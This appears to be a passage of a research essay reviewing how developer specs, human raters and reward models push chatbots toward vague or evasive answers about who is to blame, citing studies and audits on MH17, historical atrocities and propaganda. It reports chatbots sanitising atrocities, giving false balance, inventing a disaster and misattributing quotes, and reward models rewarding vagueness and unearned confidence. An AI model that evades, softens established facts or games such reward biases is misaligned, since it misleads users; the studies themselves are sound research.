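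| **Was Russia responsible for MH17?** | Claude should say yes plainly if it judges the evidence clear. | The model should give the ruling and the denial space according to their acceptance and evidence. | The model should report the ruling, and express uncertainty only if reliable information conflicts. |

All three texts settle who locked the exits, but they help much less with MH17 because each depends on a term it leaves undefined. The constitution does not specify how much evidence makes a matter clear when a government rejects it. OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts, and the purchasing principles do not specify whether a denial by an accused state is reliable information. A model could therefore give Russia's denial the same standing as the court's judgment without violating the wording of any of the three. That would be a poor reading of them, given the investigations and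 the Dutch trial that preceded that judgment.

Most of the doubt would disappear with an added rule that a denial by the accused party does not by itself make a finding contested. A government with a good case could still reopen the question by producing evidence.

A government can go further than denying the finding and make it illegal to repeat. OpenAI requires that if local law forces a model to remove something, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Under such a law, a model could leave the attribution out of an answer about MH17, but it would have to tell the user that the answer was incomplete. This rule is a real safeguard against evasion if the model follows it.

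The US principles raise a different problem when the government that disputes a ruling is also the customer. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and by mining Nicaraguan waters. The US government denied that the court had jurisdiction and rejected the judgment. A federal agency's chatbot can describe all of this accurately and calmly, as the truth-seeking principle requires. But the agency also decides whether the vendor has complied, and under the order the vendor must pay to remove the model if the agency ends the contract for non-compliance. A cautious vendor might therefore prefer a vaguer answer that mentions only "a dispute over US involvement in Nicaragua".

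### Why developers ask for restraint

Anthropic and OpenAI both give users' independence as a main reason for restraint. Anthropic argues that a model fails to help people form their own judgments if it makes a more persuasive case for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. OpenAI calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It accepts that a model with this goal will sometimes stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. In its March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI adds that it does not want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level.

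The other main reason is influence at scale. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks with a very large number of people, and that copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same choices and their mistakes compound. A chatbot that condemned the factory owner to everyone who asked could stop people from debating whether the owner was to blame, even if its verdict was wrong.

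The argument from independence also supports stating what the owner did, because users cannot judge the owner for themselves without knowing who locked the exits.

Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, much as Tuchman's reporters wanted to look fair to their critics. This aim fits less easily with attribution. If many users reject a well-supported finding, a plain report of it will look biased to them, and a developer that judges its model partly by how fair it looks has a reason to soften the report. OpenAI tested for political bias with about 500 prompts, and the most common faults were personal opinions, uneven coverage and charged language. Correcting these is mostly worthwhile, but uneven coverage is a fault only when the views deserve similar coverage. A judge that overlooks this will mark down an accurate answer about MH17 for giving the court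 more space than the Kremlin.

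## What raters and reward models prefer

Training follows raters' choices and reward models' scores, even when these conflict with the developer's principles, and researchers have tested raters and reward models directly. One of the earlier experiments found that raters favour confident answers, which we would not expect if they preferred measured wording.

### Confident answers and missed errors

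In 2023 Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They told the models to be cautious, defensive and uncertain in some answers, and authoritative, assertive and persuasive in others. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive each answer was.

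A model told to sound confident could also make more errors, so the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which raters and researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| **No added instruction** | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% |

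Raters reported the fewest errors in the style that actually contained the most errors. The sample had 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, so the differences within the last column may be partly due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too wide for chance to explain. Raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone may have persuaded many of them not to. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

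Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). That alone doesn't show which caused the other, since raters may describe a good answer as assertive. The results from the hidden instructions are better evidence. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality scores, and those written under the assertive one scored slightly above the ordinary answers.

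Another part of the study suggests that a bad impression of an answer can affect how raters judge its facts. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question. These answers were no less factually accurate than usual, but raters marked more factual errors in them. A rater put off by an angry answer about the factory fire might similarly doubt its true statement that the owner locked the exits, though nobody in this experiment rated angry answers.

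Tone therefore distorts judgments of truth, but in this experiment it favoured confidence. That should help a plain statement of blame after the inquiry has reported. It would also help the same statement on the morning after the fire, when it was still a guess, so the more obvious danger is to justified caution.

### Later work on hedging

Several later studies support the main finding and make it more precise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a marker of certainty 0.82, and statements with a marker of doubt −1.86. In human preference data, raters chose against expressions of doubt, but the answers they chose did not contain more expressions of certainty than the ones they rejected.

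The same study compared models at different stages of training and found that those that had been through preference training expressed certainty more often than doubt, while earlier versions did the reverse. This is some of the best evidence that preference training changes how confident a model sounds. Hosking and colleagues' evidence was only suggestive, because they compared models from different companies.

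Reward models favour stated confidence even when it carries no information. For *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached random confidence scores to answers and compared identical answers with different scores. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether or not raters had originally chosen the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a similar bias in AI judges. Every judge tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases about how sure the writer was, and more heavily when the phrase expressed doubt. Users also rely too much on overconfident models, as the title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) states.

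None of these studies concerns blame, but their results suggest that raters would prefer "The owner locked two exits" to "The owner may have locked two exits". That preference is right once the inquiry has established that the owner locked them. But "Two exits were locked" contains no hedge either, so a dislike of hedging gives raters no reason to prefer the sentence that names the owner.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

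Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that are longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer than they need to be. For each feature, they built matched pairs of answers.

GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by making it vaguer. Rewriting can also change other features, such as rhythm, so GPT-4o then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. The researchers discarded the original answer and compared the two rewrites, so that both texts in the comparison had been rewritten by the same model.

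They used 100 questions for each feature and two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the exaggerated version the higher score:

skew = (pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version) / (all pairs)

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of three human judges make different choices:

miscalibration = (pairs in which model and human majority disagree) / (all pairs)

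A reward model and human judges can have the same overall skew toward vague versions and still disagree on most pairs. If each prefers the vague version in 60 of 100 pairs, they could agree on as few as 20 pairs and disagree on the other 80.

The researchers tested four open reward models trained on the same preference data, and used three commercial models as AI judges. Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness, they differed on more than half. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, while people chose it far less often. The AI judges also chose vague answers more often than people did.

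In one example, the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. One answer discussed particular kinds of model and their strengths. The other listed broad topics, with phrases such as "diverse applications" and "ongoing challenges", and gave hardly any detail. Most of the human raters chose the specific answer, but the reward model chose the vague one.

This result is striking, but it may not apply directly to blame, because all the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. The topic was too specialised for ordinary raters, so three of the paper's authors judged the answers. They agreed fairly well, but they knew what the study was about and, as specialists, disliked vague answers about their own field.

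GPT-4o wrote the vague answers under instructions to touch on a wider range of topics without much detail, so they gave up depth for breadth. An answer that omits the factory owner gains no breadth by doing so, and it can still give the exact number of exits and deaths. In the printed example, the vague answer is also a series of labelled headings. The same study found that models preferred list-like answers in 89.5% of pairs, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for that format.

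### Where the taste for vagueness comes from, and a repair

The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Reward models favored such features much more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen, averaged over the five features, was 0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for human judges.

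The reward models' preference for vagueness is harder to trace. Vagueness was about as weakly linked to raters' choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so the models can't simply have copied raters who strongly preferred vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties because they are harder to prove false. This is plausible, and it would also apply to blame, since a sentence that accuses nobody can't accuse the wrong person, but they did not test it. The reward models might instead have learned to value something that tends to accompany vagueness, much as a reward for calm wording can become a penalty for attributing blame.

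To repair the models, the researchers took pairs from the training data in which neither answer was vague. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague, then trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. Retraining on 1,000 such pairs produced the 22.8-percentage-point drop in miscalibration on vagueness and also lowered skew by about 30 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

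The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 100 test questions. The 95% confidence interval for miscalibration runs from about 9 to 36 points, but excludes zero. Miscalibration on flattery and lists rose slightly after the models were retrained on those features, but the intervals for these increases include zero, so they may be noise.

The same repair could work for attribution, with one change. In the added pairs, the vague answer always loses. If the answer without a culprit always lost in the attribution pairs, the reward model would learn to favor answers that name a culprit every time, including on the morning after the fire. The added data would also need pairs about events where blame is still unsettled, in which the answer that names no one wins.

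### Neutrality as approval from both sides

The experiments described so far used subjects on which nobody takes sides, but researchers have also tested whether people like balanced answers to contested political questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of equally and as much as possible.

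The definition has two steps. An answer is on what economists call the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the answers on that frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two sides:

neutral answer = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are each side's average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step rules out answers that both sides dislike equally, such as most refusals.

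The researchers chose 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded in favor of either side. Five AI models answered in their usual way. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

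The table shows average approval from the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT, arguing the conservative side** | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| **GPT, arguing the liberal side** | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| **GPT, balanced** | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| **GPT, usual answer** | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| **Claude, usual answer** | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| **Grok, usual answer** | 0.60 | 0.61 |

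The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues. On each side, approval fell by about 0.06, or roughly 8%, when people saw a balanced answer instead of one that took their own side. It fell much further on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The researchers attribute these larger drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side.

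Participants rarely disliked balanced answers, and those who liked them often praised their respectful, neutral tone. But those who disliked them complained of false balance more often than usual. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

Participants' approval of an answer may not show that the answer is fair. They rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with a difference of at most 2% on average. Their ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion also rose and fell together so closely that they seem to measure one general impression. A developer who trained a model on any of these ratings would probably not be training it to be accurate.

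### What balanced approval would do to a settled fact

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect their definition to encourage accuracy anyway, because people will object to misleading arguments and withdraw their approval. They describe this as a hypothesis for later work.

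In an invented example, an inquiry has established who carried out an attack, and many people reject its finding. An answer that plainly states the finding gets 80% approval from those who accept it and 35% from those who reject it. An answer that presents the finding and the denial as two views gets 62% and 60%. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so the rule selects the one with the smaller gap, which is the one with false balance. Its approval among people who accept the finding would have to fall from 62% to below 15% before the rule selected the plain statement. Stray and colleagues also consider a rule that maximises the lower of the two scores, under which that approval would have to fall below 35%.

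The definition also leaves open which positions count as sides. Wikipedia decides by looking at reliable sources. Stray and colleagues prefer to include a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible. This is a reasonable way to respect people who disagree about values, but in a dispute about who fired a missile, it would give a government a reason to persuade more of its citizens to believe its denial.

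The idea first appeared in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and generated three answers. One leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and the third listed arguments for both without giving a verdict. Stray judged the third probably the right default because it included several perspectives in detail. However, that answer's conclusion described genocide as "not a standard or universally accepted term in international law", which is false because a 1948 treaty defines the crime. Stray was illustrating a structure and did not vouch for the text, but a reader checking only for balance could easily miss the error.

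Stray also regards an answer that leaves out key information as manipulative, so this does not defend evasion in principle. But the measurement is weak, because an approval survey will detect an omission only if respondents notice it and are bothered by it.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied perceived slant in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed Americans pairs of answers with the models' names removed. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

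The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. When asked about the death penalty, one Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus on this issue". The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often.

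This is a good answer on the death penalty, since people who agree on the facts can still disagree about punishment. But the instruction changed several things at once, including the vocabulary, the number of arguments and whether the model reached a conclusion, so the result doesn't show which change people liked. They may have wanted their own side's arguments included, and might have been happy with a firmer tone.

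Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later round of the study, which covered models available by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. Hall also reports that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans, so a developer who uses an AI judge to reward neutrality may be rewarding answers that readers don't see as neutral.

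Hall distinguishes perceived neutrality from truth. He gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and the model answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed that answer. Hall wants models to set out the main perspectives when a question depends on values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He says the difficulty is building models that can distinguish these two kinds of question.

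The study doesn't show how people react to a fact that embarrasses their own side. Hall told Harrison that the researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and that people might perceive even a matter-of-fact tone as biased. If they do, naming a well-established culprit could lower an answer's rating even when the wording is calm.

### How strong is the preference for calm?

Most evidence of a preference for calm wording is indirect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined it more directly by classifying the emotions in chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers were slightly more often joyful or loving, and rejected ones were marginally more often angry. Sentiment and politeness each had little influence on which answer was chosen.

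This is much weaker than the 75% preference for calm in the invented fire data. However, most answers in both groups were neutral or positive, so raters seldom saw angry ones, and even a strong dislike of them would barely show in such data. Measuring how much raters dislike heated wording would require showing it to them more often.

What raters say they value is an unreliable guide too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared features of the answers people chose with how they described those answers. An answer's information density was almost unrelated to how factual people thought it was, but phrases that signalled different viewpoints were modestly linked to how diverse people thought its viewpoints were. For five of the seven qualities in the survey, the closest match was a feature the survey had not asked about, with length, formatting and refusal language prominent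 among these. Raters may therefore notice a phrase such as "others disagree" more easily than an extra fact.

### Confident, calm and evasive

Raters can want firm answers about facts and even-handed answers about values without contradicting themselves. A person who asks how to make sloe gin, one of Hosking and colleagues' prompts, wants a recipe, and a hesitant answer is a bad one. A person who asks about abortion may be glad to find their own view treated with respect.

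"Who is to blame?" asks for both, and an answer can satisfy both preferences without naming anyone. The table uses the experiments to make predictions about five sentences that could be written about the fire after the inquiry. None of the studies used such sentences.

| Sentence | Likely effect on raters and reward models |
|---|---|
| "The owner locked two exits, and twelve people died." | It is confident and calm. It might lose marks from people who see it as hostile to business owners. |
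| "Two exits were locked, and twelve people died." | It is equally confident and calm, and gives nobody a reason to see a political slant. |
| "The owner may have locked two exits, and twelve people died." | The hedge should lower its score. |
| "Some people blame the owner, while others see a complex set of causes." | Raters might reward the balance if they see the fire as a political issue, and mark it down as unhelpful if they don't. |
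| "The owner's disgusting greed killed twelve people." | It is confident, but the heated wording and the unsupported claim about motive should both count against it. |

The second sentence is worrying because it avoids every penalty that the experiments identified. But the first does nearly as well, and it should do just as well on a subject that isn't political. A rater who knows the inquiry's findings might prefer the first because it is more informative. The experiments on tone therefore explain how an evasive answer could get a high score, but they don't show that it would beat an equally calm answer that names the owner.

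Phan and colleagues have tried to address this danger in their scoring rules. They warn their AI judge about "verdict avoidance", in which a long answer lists facts for both sides and then calls the matter a significant debate. A separate helpfulness score is meant to penalise such answers. It would penalise the fourth sentence in the table but probably not the second, which is short and factual, with no pretence of weighing anything.

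### The comparison nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have held tone fixed, varied only whether an answer names who was responsible, and measured which version raters or reward models prefer. Such an experiment is needed to connect a preference for neutral wording to a habit of evasion. Existing studies cover only parts of it. Moreno-Medina and colleagues varied whether calm news stories named a police officer, but their participants judged the officer, not the quality of the text. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured preferences between closely matched answers, but those answers were about research papers.

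*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a closely related subject. It gives models separate tasks for responsibility and blame, because mitigating facts can reduce a person's blame while the person remains responsible. It examines how models reason about these judgments but does not test whether raters reward answers for making them.

Existing preference data might still hold some evidence. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automatically finds the features behind raters' choices, so researchers don't have to guess them in advance. The method also identifies which preferences a dataset can measure. If it showed that raters had seen very few pairs of calm answers in which only one names a culprit, researchers would have to write such pairs themselves.

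## How models describe contested events

Researchers have compared thousands of answers from finished models with established accounts of massacres, famines and corruption scandals. Few of these studies score attribution of blame separately from tone, and hardly any compare a model before and after preference training. They are therefore better at showing how often answers soften or omit harm than at showing why.

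### Two versions of 500 events

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset based on 500 events in 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote two short accounts, one that follows mainstream scholarship and a false one that a government or political movement has promoted. In the true account of the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union, radiation contaminated villages, and the authorities hid it. In the false one, there was at most a small industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies. More than half of the events date from the Cold War, and 100 of the 500 are from China.

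The researchers then had a Google model, Gemma 3, write 11 requests about each event. One was a plain question. The others asked for a textbook chapter, a newspaper article, a correction of a faulty draft, a social media post, a museum label, a commemorative speech, a policy brief, a debate, a fact check and a structured data record. Five models answered all 5,500 requests. Three AI judges, including Gemma 3, compared each answer with both accounts and voted on whether it was closer to the true one.

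A second set of requests openly pushed the false account. The table gives the percentage of answers that most judges did not rate as closer to the true account.

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the false account |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok-3-mini** | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B** | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 31.6% | 96.9% |

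The last column mostly measures how readily the models follow instructions. One prompt in that set is a request for a post defending a country against false accusations, and all five models usually complied. That is a real weakness, but it is weak evidence of how they answer someone who asks in good faith.

The judges also graded the failures. Under neutral requests, very few answers endorsed the false account outright. For GPT-4.1-mini, each grade's share of all answers is roughly its share of the failures multiplied by the 11.5% failure rate.

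| Grade | Share of GPT-4.1-mini's failures | Approximate share of all its answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorses the false account** | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| **Sanitisation** | 54.5% | 6% |
| **False balance** | 28.5% | 3% |
| **Mostly factual, with flaws** | 16.2% | 2% |

About one answer in 16 softened or removed the harm (sanitisation), and about one in 30 treated the two accounts as equally valid (false balance). These estimates are rough because they combine a failure rate based on a majority vote with grades that pool the scores of three judges, who often disagreed. By the same method, Mistral-7B sanitised about 14% of its answers. Unusually, false balance made up more of Grok-3-mini's failures (44.7%) than sanitisation did.

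### What the judges were grading

Ortu and colleagues illustrate sanitisation with hypothetical examples rather than quotations from the five models. In these, a genocide becomes "population displacement during conflict" and a famine caused by the state becomes "agricultural difficulties". Each phrase omits the perpetrator as well as the harm.

The judges' instructions cover attribution. The first set tells them to ignore missing dates and minor details as long as the answer clearly identifies the atrocity and its perpetrators, and the second tells them to check that it implicates the actor in crimes by a state. But the judges give each answer a single overall grade, so one that names the government and understates the deaths can get the same grade as one that gives the death toll and omits the government. The published figures therefore don't show how many of GPT-4.1-mini's sanitised answers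 left out a culprit.

Tone affects the grade too. Under one rule, an answer fails if it corrects a few terms but keeps the false account's "positive/celebratory tone". Under another, the judge must grade an answer about an atrocity as sanitised if it lacks severe words such as "killed" or "starved". Both rules are sensible in most cases, since a cheerful article about a famine misleads people whatever facts it contains. But with these rules the study can't show whether tone and content vary independently, which is the question here. A third instruction lists the passive voice as a sign of sanitisation and gives "Deaths occurred" as the example, but that sentence is in the active voice. Moreover, in Moreno-Medina and colleagues' experiment, using a passive that named the killer barely changed whom readers held responsible.

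Some of the false balance came from the requests. The debate request called for balanced arguments for and against a claim, but judges were instructed to fail any answer that did not leave readers with the true account. A model could therefore do as the user asked, writing one fair paragraph for each side, and still fail. Debates were only one request in 11, but they were among the four kinds of request with the highest failure rates.

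Other failures look like ignorance. In the example that opens the paper, a user asks for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model made up a dam burst that drowned hundreds of people. This isn't evasion, because the model gave no sign of knowing about the Kyshtym disaster. Ignorance would also help to explain why 38% of answers about Guinea failed, compared with 11% of those about Germany. Each country has at least 50 events in the dataset, but English-language sources on Guinea under Sékou Touré are much scarcer than those on the Holocaust. A preference for neutral wording would not by itself produce that gap.

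No historian helped to write or check the accounts. One entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its own true account says the campaign began in 1968. The three AI judges agreed about 78% of the time on whether an answer passed, but only 59% of the time on the exact grade. After a correction for chance, their agreement on grades was weak (0.31 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect). Ortu and colleagues also asked five graduate students to label 30 answers, and the AI majority matched the students' majority 86% of the time. The overall failure rates are therefore fairly trustworthy as a measure of how far answers depart from the true account, but the split between sanitisation and false balance is much less trustworthy.

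All five models are small or mid-sized and date from 2024 or 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. The study also doesn't include versions of the models from before preference training, so it can't show whether that training increased or reduced sanitisation.

### One model before and after training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B. One was the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and the other was the chat version that Meta trained from it. The base model completed "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment". The chat version gave the dates of Trump's first term and described it as a period of "significant events and controversies". On access to abortion, the base model produced an argument that it should be a right, while the chat version described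 it as "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing arguments on each side.

Tam also compared the two models' internal activity. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the chat model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Along that direction, the scores for the 84 prompts spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not have the same political meaning, because the direction came from the chat model.

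An experiment by Tam gives firmer evidence. Tam artificially strengthened patterns linked to partisan rhetoric while each model was writing. When Tam strengthened a pattern from attacks on President Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version still described what the programmes "are designed to" do. Meta's training had evidently made the neutral style hard to change, at least by this method.

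Tam studied partisan framing and style but did not measure attribution, meaning whether the answers kept or dropped facts about who did what. Most of what disappears in the printed examples is opinion, such as calling Medicare for All a disaster, and readers lose little without it. The 84 prompts did include historical ones such as "The Vietnam War was", so someone could score the same pairs of answers for attribution.

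One of Tam's examples suggests that chat models may add disclaimers about differing views even outside politics. Asked to complete "The best way to cook a steak is", the base model immediately recommended searing it in a pan, while the chat version first called this "a matter of personal preference" and then gave its advice. Tam uses the prompt as a control because it has no obvious partisan answer, and the two models' cooking advice is much the same, but the chat version's answer didn't need the disclaimer. The same opening would do no harm in an answer about the factory fire if the next sentence named the owner, but it would be evasive if the answer stopped there.

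The comparison also covers more than preference training. Meta first trained the chat version on example answers, then repeatedly selected good answers from several candidates and applied direct preference optimisation. The balanced style may have come partly from the examples. Tam's result therefore supports the claim that post-training as a whole produced neutral wording in one model, but it does not show which stage was responsible.

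### A midpoint that moves with the language

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, examined where neutral text falls between the two sides of an issue. They had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the first two groups apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on the line between them.

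That neutral point depended far more on the language, which accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, than on the model, which accounted for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Systematic variation was a small share of the total, since 88% of all variation was between passages written by the same model in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the requests were worded differently. One answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually treats an issue.

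The study graded each passage's position rather than its accuracy, and none of its topics involved a culprit, so it offers only indirect evidence about how models assign blame. If a model's neutral point differs between English and Thai, the evidence can't determine that point, because the evidence is the same in both languages. A model that described the downing of flight MH17 by seeking the middle of the accounts common in each language might blame Russia more clearly in English than in Russian. Some of the language effect may come from translation, because every model received the same translated phrases and Amayuelas and colleagues had no second translation to compare.

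A separate test shows why symmetry is a poor substitute for accuracy. An AI judge compared answers that argued for and against the same position and marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. In nearly all of the uneven pairs, the model had given more help to the side in favour. The judge's marks don't show whether the models treated the other side unfairly or had better evidence for one side on some of the questions.

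### Audits of working chatbots

Most people use these models through a product, often one that can search the web. In 2025, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues tested eight free chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries for *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026). Specialists on each country wrote a short reference text. Other experts then scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

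Country averages ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 for neutrality and from 4.00 to 4.56 for tone. Balance scores were lower, ranging from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil. The balance rubric includes avoiding "motivated omission", so a low score can mean that an answer left out either a perpetrator or a point of view. The overall score is a plain average of four scores, two of which reward style. An answer that scored 5 on both neutrality and tone but only 3 on both factuality and balance would get 4 overall, slightly above the average for Indonesia or Argentina.

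The experts' comments are more useful than the scores. On West Papua, the chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and said little about the abuses by Indonesian security forces that local and specialist reports allege. On Romania's hospitals, they covered low spending and staff shortages but largely omitted a series of fires and corruption cases. Answers on India's "bulldozer justice", a campaign of demolitions that officials use as a law-and-order tactic, varied in how clearly they named the parties and chief ministers involved. Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots describe laws more precisely than they describe those who break or bend them.

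These omissions look a lot like evasion, and in some answers they probably were. But the evaluators had asked for brief descriptions, and a paragraph on how Romania's health system works can reasonably leave out one fire. A specialist will nearly always find some names missing from such a short text. The study also didn't count how often chatbots left out an actor the question was about.

Egypt is a counterexample from the same study. Several chatbots described in detail how the authorities there persecute gay and transgender people, including through police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations, and the experts scored the tone of these answers highly. The same models wrote about "tensions" in West Papua. Dragomir and colleagues attribute the difference to decades of human-rights reports on Egypt. A lack of such reports is also the most likely reason for Guinea's poor results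 in HistoricalMisinfo.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger audit, of 12,542 answers that four chatbots gave to 3,136 prompts about the news. AI judges, which the company had tuned until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. The figure was nearly 36% for questions about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The errors included wrong attributions, but Forum AI gives no separate rate for them. Its one clear example is an answer that named the wrong person, rather than one that named nobody. Claude credited two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

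Nearly a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality, usually because they leaned towards one party. In one, ChatGPT refused to call any politician legally corrupt without a conviction, then put Donald Trump at the top of a list as "the clearest top case". Such a ranking assigns blame, and there are good grounds for marking it down if the evidence offered does not support it. Forum AI does not explain whether an answer would also lose marks for reporting misconduct that a court had established. It measures accuracy, neutrality and the quality of sources, so a calm, well-sourced paragraph with no false statements could pass on all three without naming a culprit.

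NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the audit that bears most directly on attribution. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Their researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, along the lines of "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

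On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. One story, spread by Kremlin-aligned outlets, blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Google's Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign "aimed at deflecting blame". This is evidence that chatbots don't always take a middle position when two governments accuse each other. However, it is only one event, and a chatbot could pass by denying that Ukraine did it without stating that Russia did.

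By NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer passed only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Muddled answers counted as failures. Some of the failed answers stated falsehoods directly. Meta AI repeated a false claim that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, credited it to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

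The two audits don't really conflict. NPR asked about specific claims that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, and a question about who bombed a building is hard to answer without naming somebody. Dragomir and colleagues asked for general descriptions, which a model can give by writing about "tensions". The chatbots were also about a year apart, and all the ones NPR tested could search the web.

### Form of the request

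Whether a model mentions the culprit can depend on what kind of text the user requests. Park and colleagues show this by comparing summaries and stories from the same models. Two judges agreed that responsibility had been unjustifiably distorted in 6.4% of the stories but only 0.4% of the summaries. The stories left out perpetrators about six times as often as the summaries did. The models had the same training in both tasks, so preference training can't be the whole explanation, although it might have more effect when a request leaves the model more freedom.

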